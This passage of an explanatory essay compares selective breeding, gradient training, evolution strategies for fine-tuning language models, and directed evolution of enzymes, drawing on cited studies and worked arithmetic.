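where *V_m* is the variance that mutation adds per generation. In the example, the environmental variance is 750,000 kg², so mutation adds 750 per generation. With an effective size of 100, the additive variance would settle at 150,000, or 60% of its original value. The same selection would then still raise milk yield by about 280 kg per generation, using only variation that new mutations had supplied.

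Real populations would probably do worse. Hill points out that heritability doesn't track population size as closely as this formula implies, because many mutations are harmful. A mutation that raises yield but makes the animal infertile is no use to a breeder. Even so, mutation is partly why the Illinois maize kept responding to selection, although most of the response came from variation already present in 1896.

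In chickens, too, mutations are plentiful, and the difficulty is finding the useful ones. Farmers raise more than 40 billion chickens a year, enough for over 50 new mutations at every position in the genome. But almost all of these birds go to slaughter without anyone measuring them individually, and breeding companies select within much smaller elite flocks.

Commercial chickens have lost about half of the gene versions found in their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl. Most of the loss happened early in domestication. Yet the heritability of broiler weight is still about 25%. Many of the lost versions were rare, and rare versions contribute little to the differences among birds.

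Inbreeding does more immediate harm. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene version, and many such versions do damage only when both copies are present. The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, reports that the inbreeding expected in the offspring of US Holsteins rose from 7.5% for cows born in 2015 to 9.4% for those born in 2020, and that each additional percentage point lowers milk yield by 64 pounds. The rise therefore reduced yield by about 120 pounds, compared with a genetic gain of 1,504 pounds.

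So inbreeding has offset only a small part of the improvement in milk so far, but it is rising fast enough to be a concern. If a generation takes two and a half years, inbreeding is rising by about 1% per generation, as it would in an idealised population of 50. Robertson's limit at that effective size is half what it would be at 100.

### Gain now against gain later

Breeding from fewer parents raises the intensity of selection but lowers the effective population size. Suppose a breeder has 500 males and 500 females to choose from and uses the best 40 males and 100 females. The average intensity is 1.63, and the effective size is about 114 if all the parents contribute equally. Using only the best 10 males with the same 100 females raises the average intensity to 1.91, so the next generation improves 17% more. But the effective size falls to 36, which cuts Robertson's limit by more than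 60%.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) describes two small lines of mice bred for long shinbones relative to body mass. Each line began with 14 pairs. Every generation, the researchers formed 16 breeding pairs from the offspring with the longest shins for their size, about 15–20% of the total, and avoided pairing siblings. A control line followed the same scheme with randomly chosen parents.

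The chosen parents were 0.73 standard deviations above average in one line and 0.62 in the other, and the lines improved by 0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations per generation. Dividing each line's improvement by its parents' advantage gives a heritability of about 0.4 in both. After 20 generations, the shins in the selected lines were 13% longer, a change of about five standard deviations, while the control line showed no trend.

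The researchers also sequenced the mice's DNA. The number of variable positions fell from about 6.7 million to 5.8 million in 17 generations of strong selection for long legs, but it fell by nearly the same amount in the control line. The small number of parents caused the loss, and selection added almost nothing.

When a population has so few parents, chance also affects which helpful variants it keeps. Eight regions of the genome changed more than the infinitesimal model would predict. Both lines started with the favoured versions of all eight, but only two of the regions changed strongly in both.

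Twenty generations are too few to show when a fast method falls behind a slow one, so geneticists use simulations. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022) simulated 50 generations of a livestock population, with 100 males and 100 females breeding in each. They compared genomic selection with pedigree selection and with the simplest method, choosing animals by their own performance.

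Genomic selection that also used the animals' own records was fastest at first in every version. It was still ahead after 50 generations when gene effects were additive, but the simplest method overtook it when the researchers included interactions between genes (epistasis), based on measurements in yeast. The simplest method had kept about 40% of the original genetic variance, compared with 24% under genomic selection.

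Epistasis made genomic selection less accurate because each gene's effect depended on which versions of other genes were common, and selection kept changing which ones were. By the end, the effects of the genes that still varied had a correlation of only 0.45 with their original effects. Records from earlier generations were therefore a poor guide to which genes to favour, and accuracy fell to about that of the simplest method.

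The simulations measured progress per generation, which weakens this result as evidence against genomic selection. If genomic selection halves the generation interval, a breeder can complete 50 generations with it in the time the slower method takes to complete 25. The simplest method pulled ahead only late in the simulations, and a real breeder would have to wait much longer for that advantage.

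Breeders may also be able to avoid much of the trade-off. Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, simulated several ways to protect variation over 50 generations. Giving extra weight to rare helpful gene versions reduced early gains by 1.2% and took 25 generations to make up the loss. Marking animals down for being closely related to the other top candidates did not reduce short-term gains, and it raised the eventual gain by 4.3%.

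The best combination of methods gave 5.1% more gain than selecting on breeding value alone and slowed inbreeding by 37.3%. The simulations assumed that gene effects add up, so they don't show how well the methods would work when genes interact (epistasis). Pook and colleagues think breeders need such methods soon, citing increasing reports of falling heritability and damage from inbreeding in commercial populations.

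### Rates in domesticated and wild populations

Breeding looks much faster than natural selection in the modern records, but not in the archaeological record of crops. In *Archaeological data reveal slow rates of evolution during plant domestication*, Purugganan and Fuller (2011) used remains of 11 species from 60 sites and found that crops had evolved no faster than wild species, and in some cases more slowly.

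The ears of wild cereals shatter when ripe, scattering their seeds. One of the main changes under domestication was the loss of this shattering, so that the ears kept their seeds until harvest. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, found that this change took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. They concluded that crops changed at rates broadly similar to those in studies of wild species, which average about 0.03 haldanes.

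Their formula contained an error, however. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, published corrected figures along with new ones:

| Crop | Trait | Period | Haldanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | Grain breadth | 9500–6950 BC | 0.0011 |
| Einkorn wheat | Grain breadth | 9725–6450 BC | 0.0012 |
| Rice | Loss of shattering | 5700–3500 BC | 0.0036 |
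| Kodo millet | Grain breadth | 500–115 BC | 0.0050 |
| Rye, longer estimate | Grain breadth | 1255–340 BC | 0.0022 |
| Rye, shorter estimate | Grain breadth | 1255–450 BC | 0.0065 |

All of these rates are well below 0.03. Barley grains broadened by about 2.8 standard deviations in about 2,550 generations, while the Longshanks mice changed by nearly twice as much in 20 generations.

The breeder's equation suggests that selection on early crops was weak. If the heritability of barley grain size was 0.4, the plants that supplied the next year's seed had grains that were on average only about 0.003 standard deviations larger than the rest. The Longshanks researchers selected more than 200 times as strongly. Larger seeds may have spread because they sprouted better when farmers buried them in tilled soil, and farmers were probably not picking out the largest grains. In *A re‐evaluation of the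 domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018) describe selection on early cereals as about as weak as natural selection. They also cite evidence that farmers kept replenishing their crops with seed from wild stands, which would have diluted any progress.

Ancient DNA is consistent with this gradual change. Geneticists had expected crops to lose much of their diversity early in domestication, when farmers took a small sample of wild plants and selected strongly among them. Allaby and colleagues found no sign of such a drop in barley, maize or sorghum. In sorghum, diversity declined steadily.

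Kodo millet and rye changed faster than wheat and barley. Both began as weeds in other crops, and the farmers who started to sow them already knew how to grow cereals. Fuller and colleagues suggest that these farmers selected more consciously. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the two crops changed over shorter periods, and rates over short periods tend to be higher. The two estimates for rye differ threefold because they use different end dates, and the faster one is based on only 30 grains. *Evolution of crop phenotypic spaces through domestication* notes that few crops have long archaeological records and that researchers still disagree about how deliberate early selection was.

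The length of the interval also weakens the comparison with wild species. Most wild rates come from studies lasting years or decades, so a wild rate of 0.03 and an early farming rate of 0.001 don't show that natural selection works 30 times as fast as early farming.

A fairer comparison would use similar traits over similar periods. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018) attempted this in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, using museum skulls mostly from the past 150 years. They measured 12 kinds of dog, one breed of pig, wolves from one part of Russia and wild boar from around Berlin. The median rate was 0.016 haldanes in the domestic animals and 0.019 in the wild ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

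This is good evidence that domestic animals do not change faster in every respect, but weak evidence of how fast breeding can go, because many of the breeders were not trying to change the skull measurements that the study used. The Siberian huskies lived before kennel clubs recognised the breed, and people probably selected them for how well they worked. Pig breeders care more about growth than head shape. The comparison also includes only two wild populations, and their results differ. The wolves changed much faster than the typical dog breed, while the boar changed more slowly than the pigs.

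The samples were also small, at 7 to 72 skulls per group. Bull terriers have visibly developed an egg-shaped head, but with 17 skulls the trend was not statistically significant. Among the dogs, only the St Bernards, with 72 skulls, showed significant changes. Small samples can also exaggerate change. When the researchers compared rates, they ignored whether each measurement had risen or fallen, so random errors in either direction counted as evolution. Chihuahuas had the highest rate of any dog, but it was based on 30 skulls covering 22 years and was not significantly different from zero.

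Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra also collected rates for traits that breeders did try to change. Their rates in haldanes are hard to use here, because some appear to divide by the spread of yearly averages rather than the spread among animals, which is much wider. Percentages avoid this problem. The table converts their figures and adds the broilers and Holsteins:

| Population and trait | Change per year |
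|---|---|
| Broilers, weight at eight weeks, 1957–2001 | 3.6% |
| US Holsteins, breeding value for milk, 2015–2020 | about 1.2% |
| Two pig breeds, weight gain and fat thickness, 1930–1990 | 0.7% |
| Swedish trotting horses, racing time, 1976–1994 | 0.2% |
| Dogs and pigs, skull measurements (median) | 0.08% |
| Greyhounds, winning time in the English Derby, 1929–2011 | 0.06% |
| Wild animals in undisturbed habitats, various traits (median) | 0.3% |
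| Wild animals in habitats altered by people, various traits (median) | 0.9% |

Percentages make weight seem to change faster than length, since an animal that grows 1% in every dimension becomes about 3% heavier. Dividing the broiler figure by three corrects for this, and the result is still about four times the median for undisturbed wild populations. Racing greyhounds have improved at a rate well below that median, although their owners have a strong incentive to breed for speed. The rate therefore depends at least as much on the trait as on whether people are doing the selecting.

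Natural selection can also match breeding over short periods. The fastest undisturbed wild population in Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra's comparison changed at 0.49 haldanes, faster than the Longshanks mice. Hill gives the example of guppies. After researchers moved them to streams with different predators, the fish changed in size at rates similar to those in laboratory selection experiments.

Breeding differs most from natural selection in how long the change continues. A population changing at 0.49 haldanes would move nearly 50 standard deviations in 100 generations if it kept that pace, but wild populations do not sustain it. Selection on them weakens as they approach a new optimum, or reverses when conditions change. The high-oil maize never reached an optimum because the Illinois researchers, who began in 1896, were still selecting for more oil a century later.

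## How gradients compare with random changes in training a network

The Illinois researchers could choose which maize plants to breed from, but they could not calculate which genetic changes would raise the oil content. In a neural network, backpropagation makes that kind of calculation for every parameter at once, using only a few times as much computing as running the network.

### One training step and its cost

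One example is a network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*. It multiplies its input by *a*, then multiplies the result by *b*. The input is 2, the right answer is 5, and the parameters start at *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5.

In the forward pass, the network computes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 0.5 = 3. The output is 2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals 2.

Backpropagation then works from the output to the input. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −2, so a slightly higher output would lower the loss. The output is 6 times *b*, so the slope for *b* is −2 × 6 = −12. To find the slope for *a*, the algorithm first multiplies −2 by *b*, which gives a slope of −1 for the middle value. It then multiplies −1 by the input, which gives a slope of −2 for *a*.

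With a step size of 0.01, the update raises *b* to 0.62 and *a* to 3.02. The output rises to 3.74 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.79. In practice, the algorithm averages the slopes over a batch of examples before each update.

In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication. In the backward pass it is usually used in two, one to find its own slope and one to pass a slope back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore needs about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and a whole training step needs about as much as three forward passes. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Finding the slopes by nudging each parameter separately would take 1,001 forward passes for a thousand parameters and about a billion for a billion parameters.

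Backpropagation needs extra memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate values, such as the 6 in the example, until the backward pass uses them.

### What a random trial is worth

A program without backpropagation can measure the slope of the loss in one direction at a time. It shifts all the parameters slightly along a random direction, then shifts them the opposite way, and compares the two losses. This takes two forward passes.

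Let *g* be the gradient, *d* the number of parameters and *u* a random direction of length 1. The slope along *u* is *g*·*u*. In any set of *d* directions at right angles to one another, the squared slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient. No direction is favoured, so each has the same share on average:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(g\cdot u)^2\right] = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{d}$$

If the loss has the same curvature λ in every direction, the best step along a direction with slope *s* lowers the loss by *s*²/(2λ). The best step along the gradient *g* lowers it by ‖*g*‖²/(2λ). In a network with *d* parameters, a step along a random direction achieves 1/*d* of that on average, so matching one gradient step takes about *d* random trials. With 1,000 parameters, those trials take about 2,000 forward passes, compared with 3 for the gradient step.

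This assumes that the program takes a step after each trial. It does worse if it makes all the trials from one point and averages them. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the squared error of an average over *N* random directions is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared gradient. With 1,000 parameters and 1,000 trials, the error is about as large as the gradient itself, and the best step along this estimate makes about half the progress of a true gradient step.

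Researchers had used random search since the 1960s, but they had no formula for how the computation it needs grows with the number of parameters, *d*, until Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny provided one in a 2011 preprint. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes their method, which multiplies a random direction by the slope measured along it. On average, the result equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the function. But the result's average squared length is about *d* times that of the true gradient, so the steps have to be about *d* times smaller. The proof assumes that the function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that its slope does not change too abruptly.

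In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied convex problems with noisy measurements. They found that after the same number of steps, methods using pairs of function values have an error at most about √*d* times that of gradient methods, where *d* is the number of parameters. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so matching the gradient methods' error takes at most about *d* times as many steps. They also proved that no method limited to function values can do much better on every convex problem.

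These results concern the hardest convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. The simple derivation also assumes equal curvature in every direction, and this assumption is its weak point when researchers apply it to large networks.

### Evolution strategies on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it for particular tasks. The dimension penalty suggests that random trials would be impractical for a network with billions of parameters. Earlier evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters.

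Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters using a population of only 30. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds a small random number to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies on a set of questions. It then moves the original model by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

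Here ε*ᵢ* is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, *N* is 30 and α sets the step size. *Zᵢ* is the copy's score minus the average, in standard deviations. The model moves towards the changes made to copies that scored above average and away from those made to the others.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that also learn from scores but adjust the parameters with gradients. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, using the better of two GRPO settings:

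| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on every model, although the researchers tuned those methods separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolution run. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched the reinforcement learning score with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

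Another group could not reproduce the evolution strategy's lead over GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on four tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the smallest Llama model. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On Countdown, their evolution strategy brought the Llama model to 15.2%, close to the 16.8% in the table, but their GRPO reached 37.6% rather than 14.5%. The original lead seems to have depended on a weak GRPO baseline, at least for that model.

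Other results fall in between. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading tasks. The evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on three of the four tasks after 100 steps. After 300 steps it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Cognizant, where much of the original team works, published an update, also titled *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026). It describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks, a more modest claim than the Countdown results suggested. The abstract of the conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* no longer lists sample efficiency among the method's advantages.

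It would still be remarkable if a method that uses 30 random trials per step roughly matched reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning estimates its gradients from pass-or-fail scores here, so they are very noisy. Pretraining is a harder test for random trials because its gradients are computed from the correct next token at every position in the text.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues attempted this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). They first had to make large populations practical. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million parameters, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs that many random numbers for each copy. Their method, EGGROLL, draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies each entry in one by each entry in the other. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the squared error for a layer of that size.

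Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model from scratch using random trials, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its loss on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, and a population of two did much worse. The two models had different designs, and the conventional one was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers usually use Adam for that type of model. The experiment shows that random trials can pretrain a language model, but it supports the view that they are very inefficient when an informative gradient is available.

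EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. This is partly because EGGROLL leaves more memory free, so each GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. These results can't be compared with GRPO, which needed too much memory at that size.

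### Why thirty trials can be enough

By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, a gradient estimate from 30 trials on a model with 7 billion parameters has a squared error about 230 million times the squared gradient. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of distance, with the model moving about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement.

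The main explanation is that most of this irrelevant movement does no harm. If the scores contain no measurement noise and the random changes are small, the model of Dailey and colleagues gives an expected gain per step of about

$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,C$$

where *C* is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Curvature here means how quickly performance falls away on both sides. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so adding a billion parameters in directions where performance is flat changes nothing.

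For example, suppose that ‖*g*‖ is 1, α is 0.1 and *N* is 30, and that performance has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. Random movement then lowers performance by 0.017, so the model gains 0.083 instead of 0.1. If performance had the same curvature in a million directions, random movement would lower it by 167, and the population would have to be 300,000 to bring that figure back to 0.017. The dimension penalty therefore depends roughly on the number of curved directions, and a pretrained model may have few of them.

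Evidence for this idea existed before anyone tried evolution strategies on large language models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can work about as well when it adjusts only a small number of combinations of the parameters. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested random changes on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Small populations still found improvements in the larger models, as expected if the number of important directions does not grow with model size.

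Hoy and colleagues found further support in how far the parameters moved. If most directions have no effect on the score, the model should wander through them at random. After *T* steps, its squared distance from the start should then be

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

With the experiment's settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 copies), the predicted distance is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the model a distance of only 1.0.

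Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 altered copies per step. Partway through training, nearly every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model continued to improve. With 7 billion parameters, random changes are nearly the same length, differing by about one part in 100,000. Curvature therefore lowers every copy's score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences between scores still contain information about the slope.

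Smaller random changes produced some copies that were better than the original, but training was slower because measurement noise hid the differences among the copies. Training was also slower when the researchers followed only the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging.

Evolution strategies use the scores of bad variants to measure a slope, so they resemble a very noisy gradient method more than selection among mutants. Natural selection could not improve an asexual population in this way, because if every mutant is less fit than its parent, selection removes them all.

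The evidence that only a few directions matter is mostly indirect. Liang and colleagues did not measure the full range of curvatures. The Sudoku result also sets a minimum number of directions, because in Dailey and colleagues' model, copies can average *k* standard deviations below the original only if the curvature involves at least 2*k*² directions. A gap of three standard deviations requires at least 18. Pretraining does not seem essential, since the same pattern appeared in a network with 60,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random start, with a population of 16.

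Two recent papers weaken the related case that better models are plentiful near a pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* (2026) had reported that random changes to a large pretrained model often produce a version that is better at a given task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models and retested the best 20 on new mathematics questions. In 12 of the models, some of the 20 were still better than the original, but on average only a fifth were. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the parameters alone and added random numbers to the model's output scores for each token. On most reasoning tasks this worked as well as changing the parameters, or better. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers and then selecting and voting among them. This does not explain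 how an evolution strategy improves a single model over hundreds of steps.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that random changes to billions of parameters are so nearly perpendicular to any useful direction that training becomes ineffective and unstable. It therefore searches only a few directions that gradient methods have already found. The results above are evidence against the claim that training becomes ineffective, but using gradients to choose the directions is a sensible way to reduce wasted search.

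Movement that is irrelevant to one task may also damage another. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn and tested its general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that performance on an older task kept falling long after performance on the new task had stopped improving. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) reply in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* that the lost ability is often recoverable and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses.

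### Reinforcement learning as a middle case

Reinforcement learning combines random trials with gradients. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. A program checks and scores the answers. Backpropagation then computes how to change the parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

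If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their scores are the same, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The gradient removes the need to search through billions of parameters, but the model still has to find a right answer by chance. Pretraining has already made sensible answers far more likely than random text, much as past selection can make useful mutations more likely. But the high score for a right answer to the current question does not make the model more likely to give that answer until after the update.

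Qwen's smallest model solved 0.1% of Countdown puzzles before training. If every puzzle were equally hard, a group of eight answers would include a right one less than 1% of the time, and a group of 30 about 3% of the time. PPO and GRPO both left the model at or below 0.5%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters directly can produce a better model to continue from, whereas reinforcement learning is limited to answers the weak model already gives.

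### Information in a score and in a token

A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information. If the chance of passing is *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail score gives an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success, *p*, is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1% and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. A score that is nearly always the same gives very little information on average, although a rare success gives a lot.

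Supervised training, which includes pretraining, shows the model the correct next token. If the model had given that token a probability of 1 in 8, seeing it provides 3 bits. At that rate, a 1,000-token text provides 3,000 bits, whereas a 1,000-token answer graded only as pass or fail provides at most one bit. Much of the information in the text is useless, however, because it concerns wording that no model could predict.

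*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 could store about 3 bits per training token, based on about 10¹² parameters at 30 bits each and about 10¹³ tokens. Measured capacity is lower. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model on random sequences, which it could only memorise, and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that capacity, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.4 bits per token, still far more than a single pass-or-fail score provides per token when spread over thousands of tokens.

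Tan and colleagues also taught a model three-digit addition with each kind of training, once by showing it the answers (supervised training) and once with GRPO. At the same accuracy, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO. In a related test, they planted secret numbers in the answers to some of the training examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for it.

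The result on secrets shows a real limit of learning from scores, but the result on addition shows that storing more does not mean learning more, since both models added equally well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises a stronger objection. A developer can use a model's successful answers for supervised training, which provides information about every token. If bits per token determined progress, this should easily beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well.

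One likely reason is that a bit about whether an answer is right can be more useful than many bits about how to phrase it. A pretrained model may also need little new information to do much better. *Neural Thickets* cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters, which total 416 bits even at 32 bits each.

The kind of score also affects how many random trials an evolution strategy needs. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training can succeed with a population of one when the score measures how much probability the model gives to the correct tokens, but often needs about 30 when the score is pass-or-fail. Two altered copies of the model may get the same number of questions right, and comparing them then gives no information, but their probabilities will almost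 always differ slightly. Model size may matter too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* finds that larger models need smaller populations, contrary to what the simple dimension penalty predicts.

### What limits gradient training

A gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, but not how far to go. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size above 0.02, each step overshoots the minimum in the steep direction by more than the last, so the loss grows. A step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum in the steep direction in one step, but each step closes only 1% of the remaining distance in the gentle direction, so getting 99% of the way there takes about 460 steps. Adam reduces this problem by giving each parameter its own step size, but it cannot remove the problem when the steep direction involves many parameters at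 once.

Noise limits progress late in training. Each gradient is estimated from a batch of examples, and halving its random error takes a batch four times as large. This error matters little early in training, when the slopes are steep, but near a minimum it can be larger than the slope. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics questions with fixed settings. Its score rose and then fell with both GRPO and an evolution strategy. They explain this as rapid progress in the steep directions followed by random drift in the flatter ones. Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow the progress.

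More training cannot make up for poor data, because the gradient only points towards a lower loss on the examples in the training set. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, half a million added parameters trained on 800 random sequences stored 98% of their content. The loss fell sharply although there was nothing general to learn. In similar tests on a smaller model, training on some random sequences gave essentially no help in predicting others.

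Computation limits training even though each gradient takes little of it. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a full training step takes about six. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁰ operations. The steps also have to happen in order, since each gradient depends on the parameters that the previous step produced. More computers can process a larger batch, but this helps less once the gradient is accurate. Memory is often a tighter constraint. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang) notes that random trials avoid the memory that backpropagation needs, but each trial returns only a single number.

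Some objectives have no useful gradient. If a program marks an answer right or wrong, a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the mark the same, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by calculating how the probability of each answer changes with the parameters, while evolution strategies need only the score. Sarkar and colleagues used their evolution strategy to train a language model whose parameters were all 8-bit integers, and to train a trading program directly on its profit. Random trials may be the practical choice for such problems, even if they are inefficient.

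Gradient training also depends on where it starts. Suppose that *a* and *b* both start at zero in the two-parameter network from the beginning of this section. The middle value is then zero, so the slope for *b* is zero. Backpropagation multiplies by *b* to calculate the slope for *a*, so that slope is zero as well. Gradient training therefore never changes the parameters, although *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5 would give exactly the right answer. However, half of all small random changes to the two parameters would improve the network. Developers avoid this particular problem by starting from random values.

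Starting from a pretrained model makes fine-tuning much easier, but it also affects where training ends. When Hoy and colleagues moved the parameters in a straight line from the GRPO solution to the evolution strategy's solution, accuracy never dropped sharply. The two methods had changed the model in nearly unrelated directions and by very different distances, but both had stayed in the region of good solutions around the pretrained model.

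## Changes proposed from knowledge, in proteins and in computer code

Many things people want to improve have no gradient to follow. An enzyme is a protein, a chain of amino acids, and each position holds one of 20 kinds with nothing in between. A computer program with half an edit in it usually won't run. Engineers therefore have to test whole changes, but they can use what they know to pick changes that are likely to work. Their variation is directed to the extent that their picks are better than chance.

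Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the knowledge costs. If making a candidate costs *k*, testing it costs *c*, and a share *p* of candidates turn out to be improvements, the average cost of finding one improvement is

$$\frac{k+c}{p}$$

Suppose random variants of an enzyme cost a cent each to make and one in 1,000 helps, while designed variants cost $20 each and one in 20 helps. If a test costs $10, an improvement costs about $10,000 by random search and $600 by design. If a test costs a tenth of a cent, an improvement costs about $11 by random search and $400 by design. Knowledge is therefore most valuable when tests are expensive, and undirected mutation remains common in laboratories that can test cheaply.

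### Random mutation in the laboratory

In laboratory directed evolution, an experimenter copies the gene for an enzyme under conditions that cause errors and puts the copies into bacteria, so that each bacterium makes one variant. The experimenter tests the variants and starts the next round from the best. As in breeding, the mutations are usually random and only the selection is directed.

*Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* dates the first demonstration to 1993, when Chen and Arnold adapted the enzyme subtilisin E to work in a solvent that normally almost stops it. They tested about 4,000 variants over several rounds, and their best version was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. Most of the helpful changes were in loops on the enzyme's surface, away from the site where the reaction happens. A chemist choosing mutations by reasoning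 would probably have started at that site, so it helped that random mutation doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes and about 16 million possible pairs. A few thousand tests can sample the single changes reasonably well but hardly any of the pairs. Pairs matter because one change can alter the effect of another, an interaction called epistasis that Chen and Arnold also found. The best pair may consist of two changes that are useless on their own, and a search that keeps one improvement at a time will miss such a pair.

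Better tests can speed up the search without improving the mutations. *Genuine Directed Evolution In Test Tube (GENie)* describes a random library of more than 10 million variants of an enzyme that oxidises the sugar galactose. The researchers used magnets to separate the cells with more active enzymes before measuring any individually. Of the 96 variants they then measured, 37 were at least 1.5 times as active as the original, compared with 3 before the separation.

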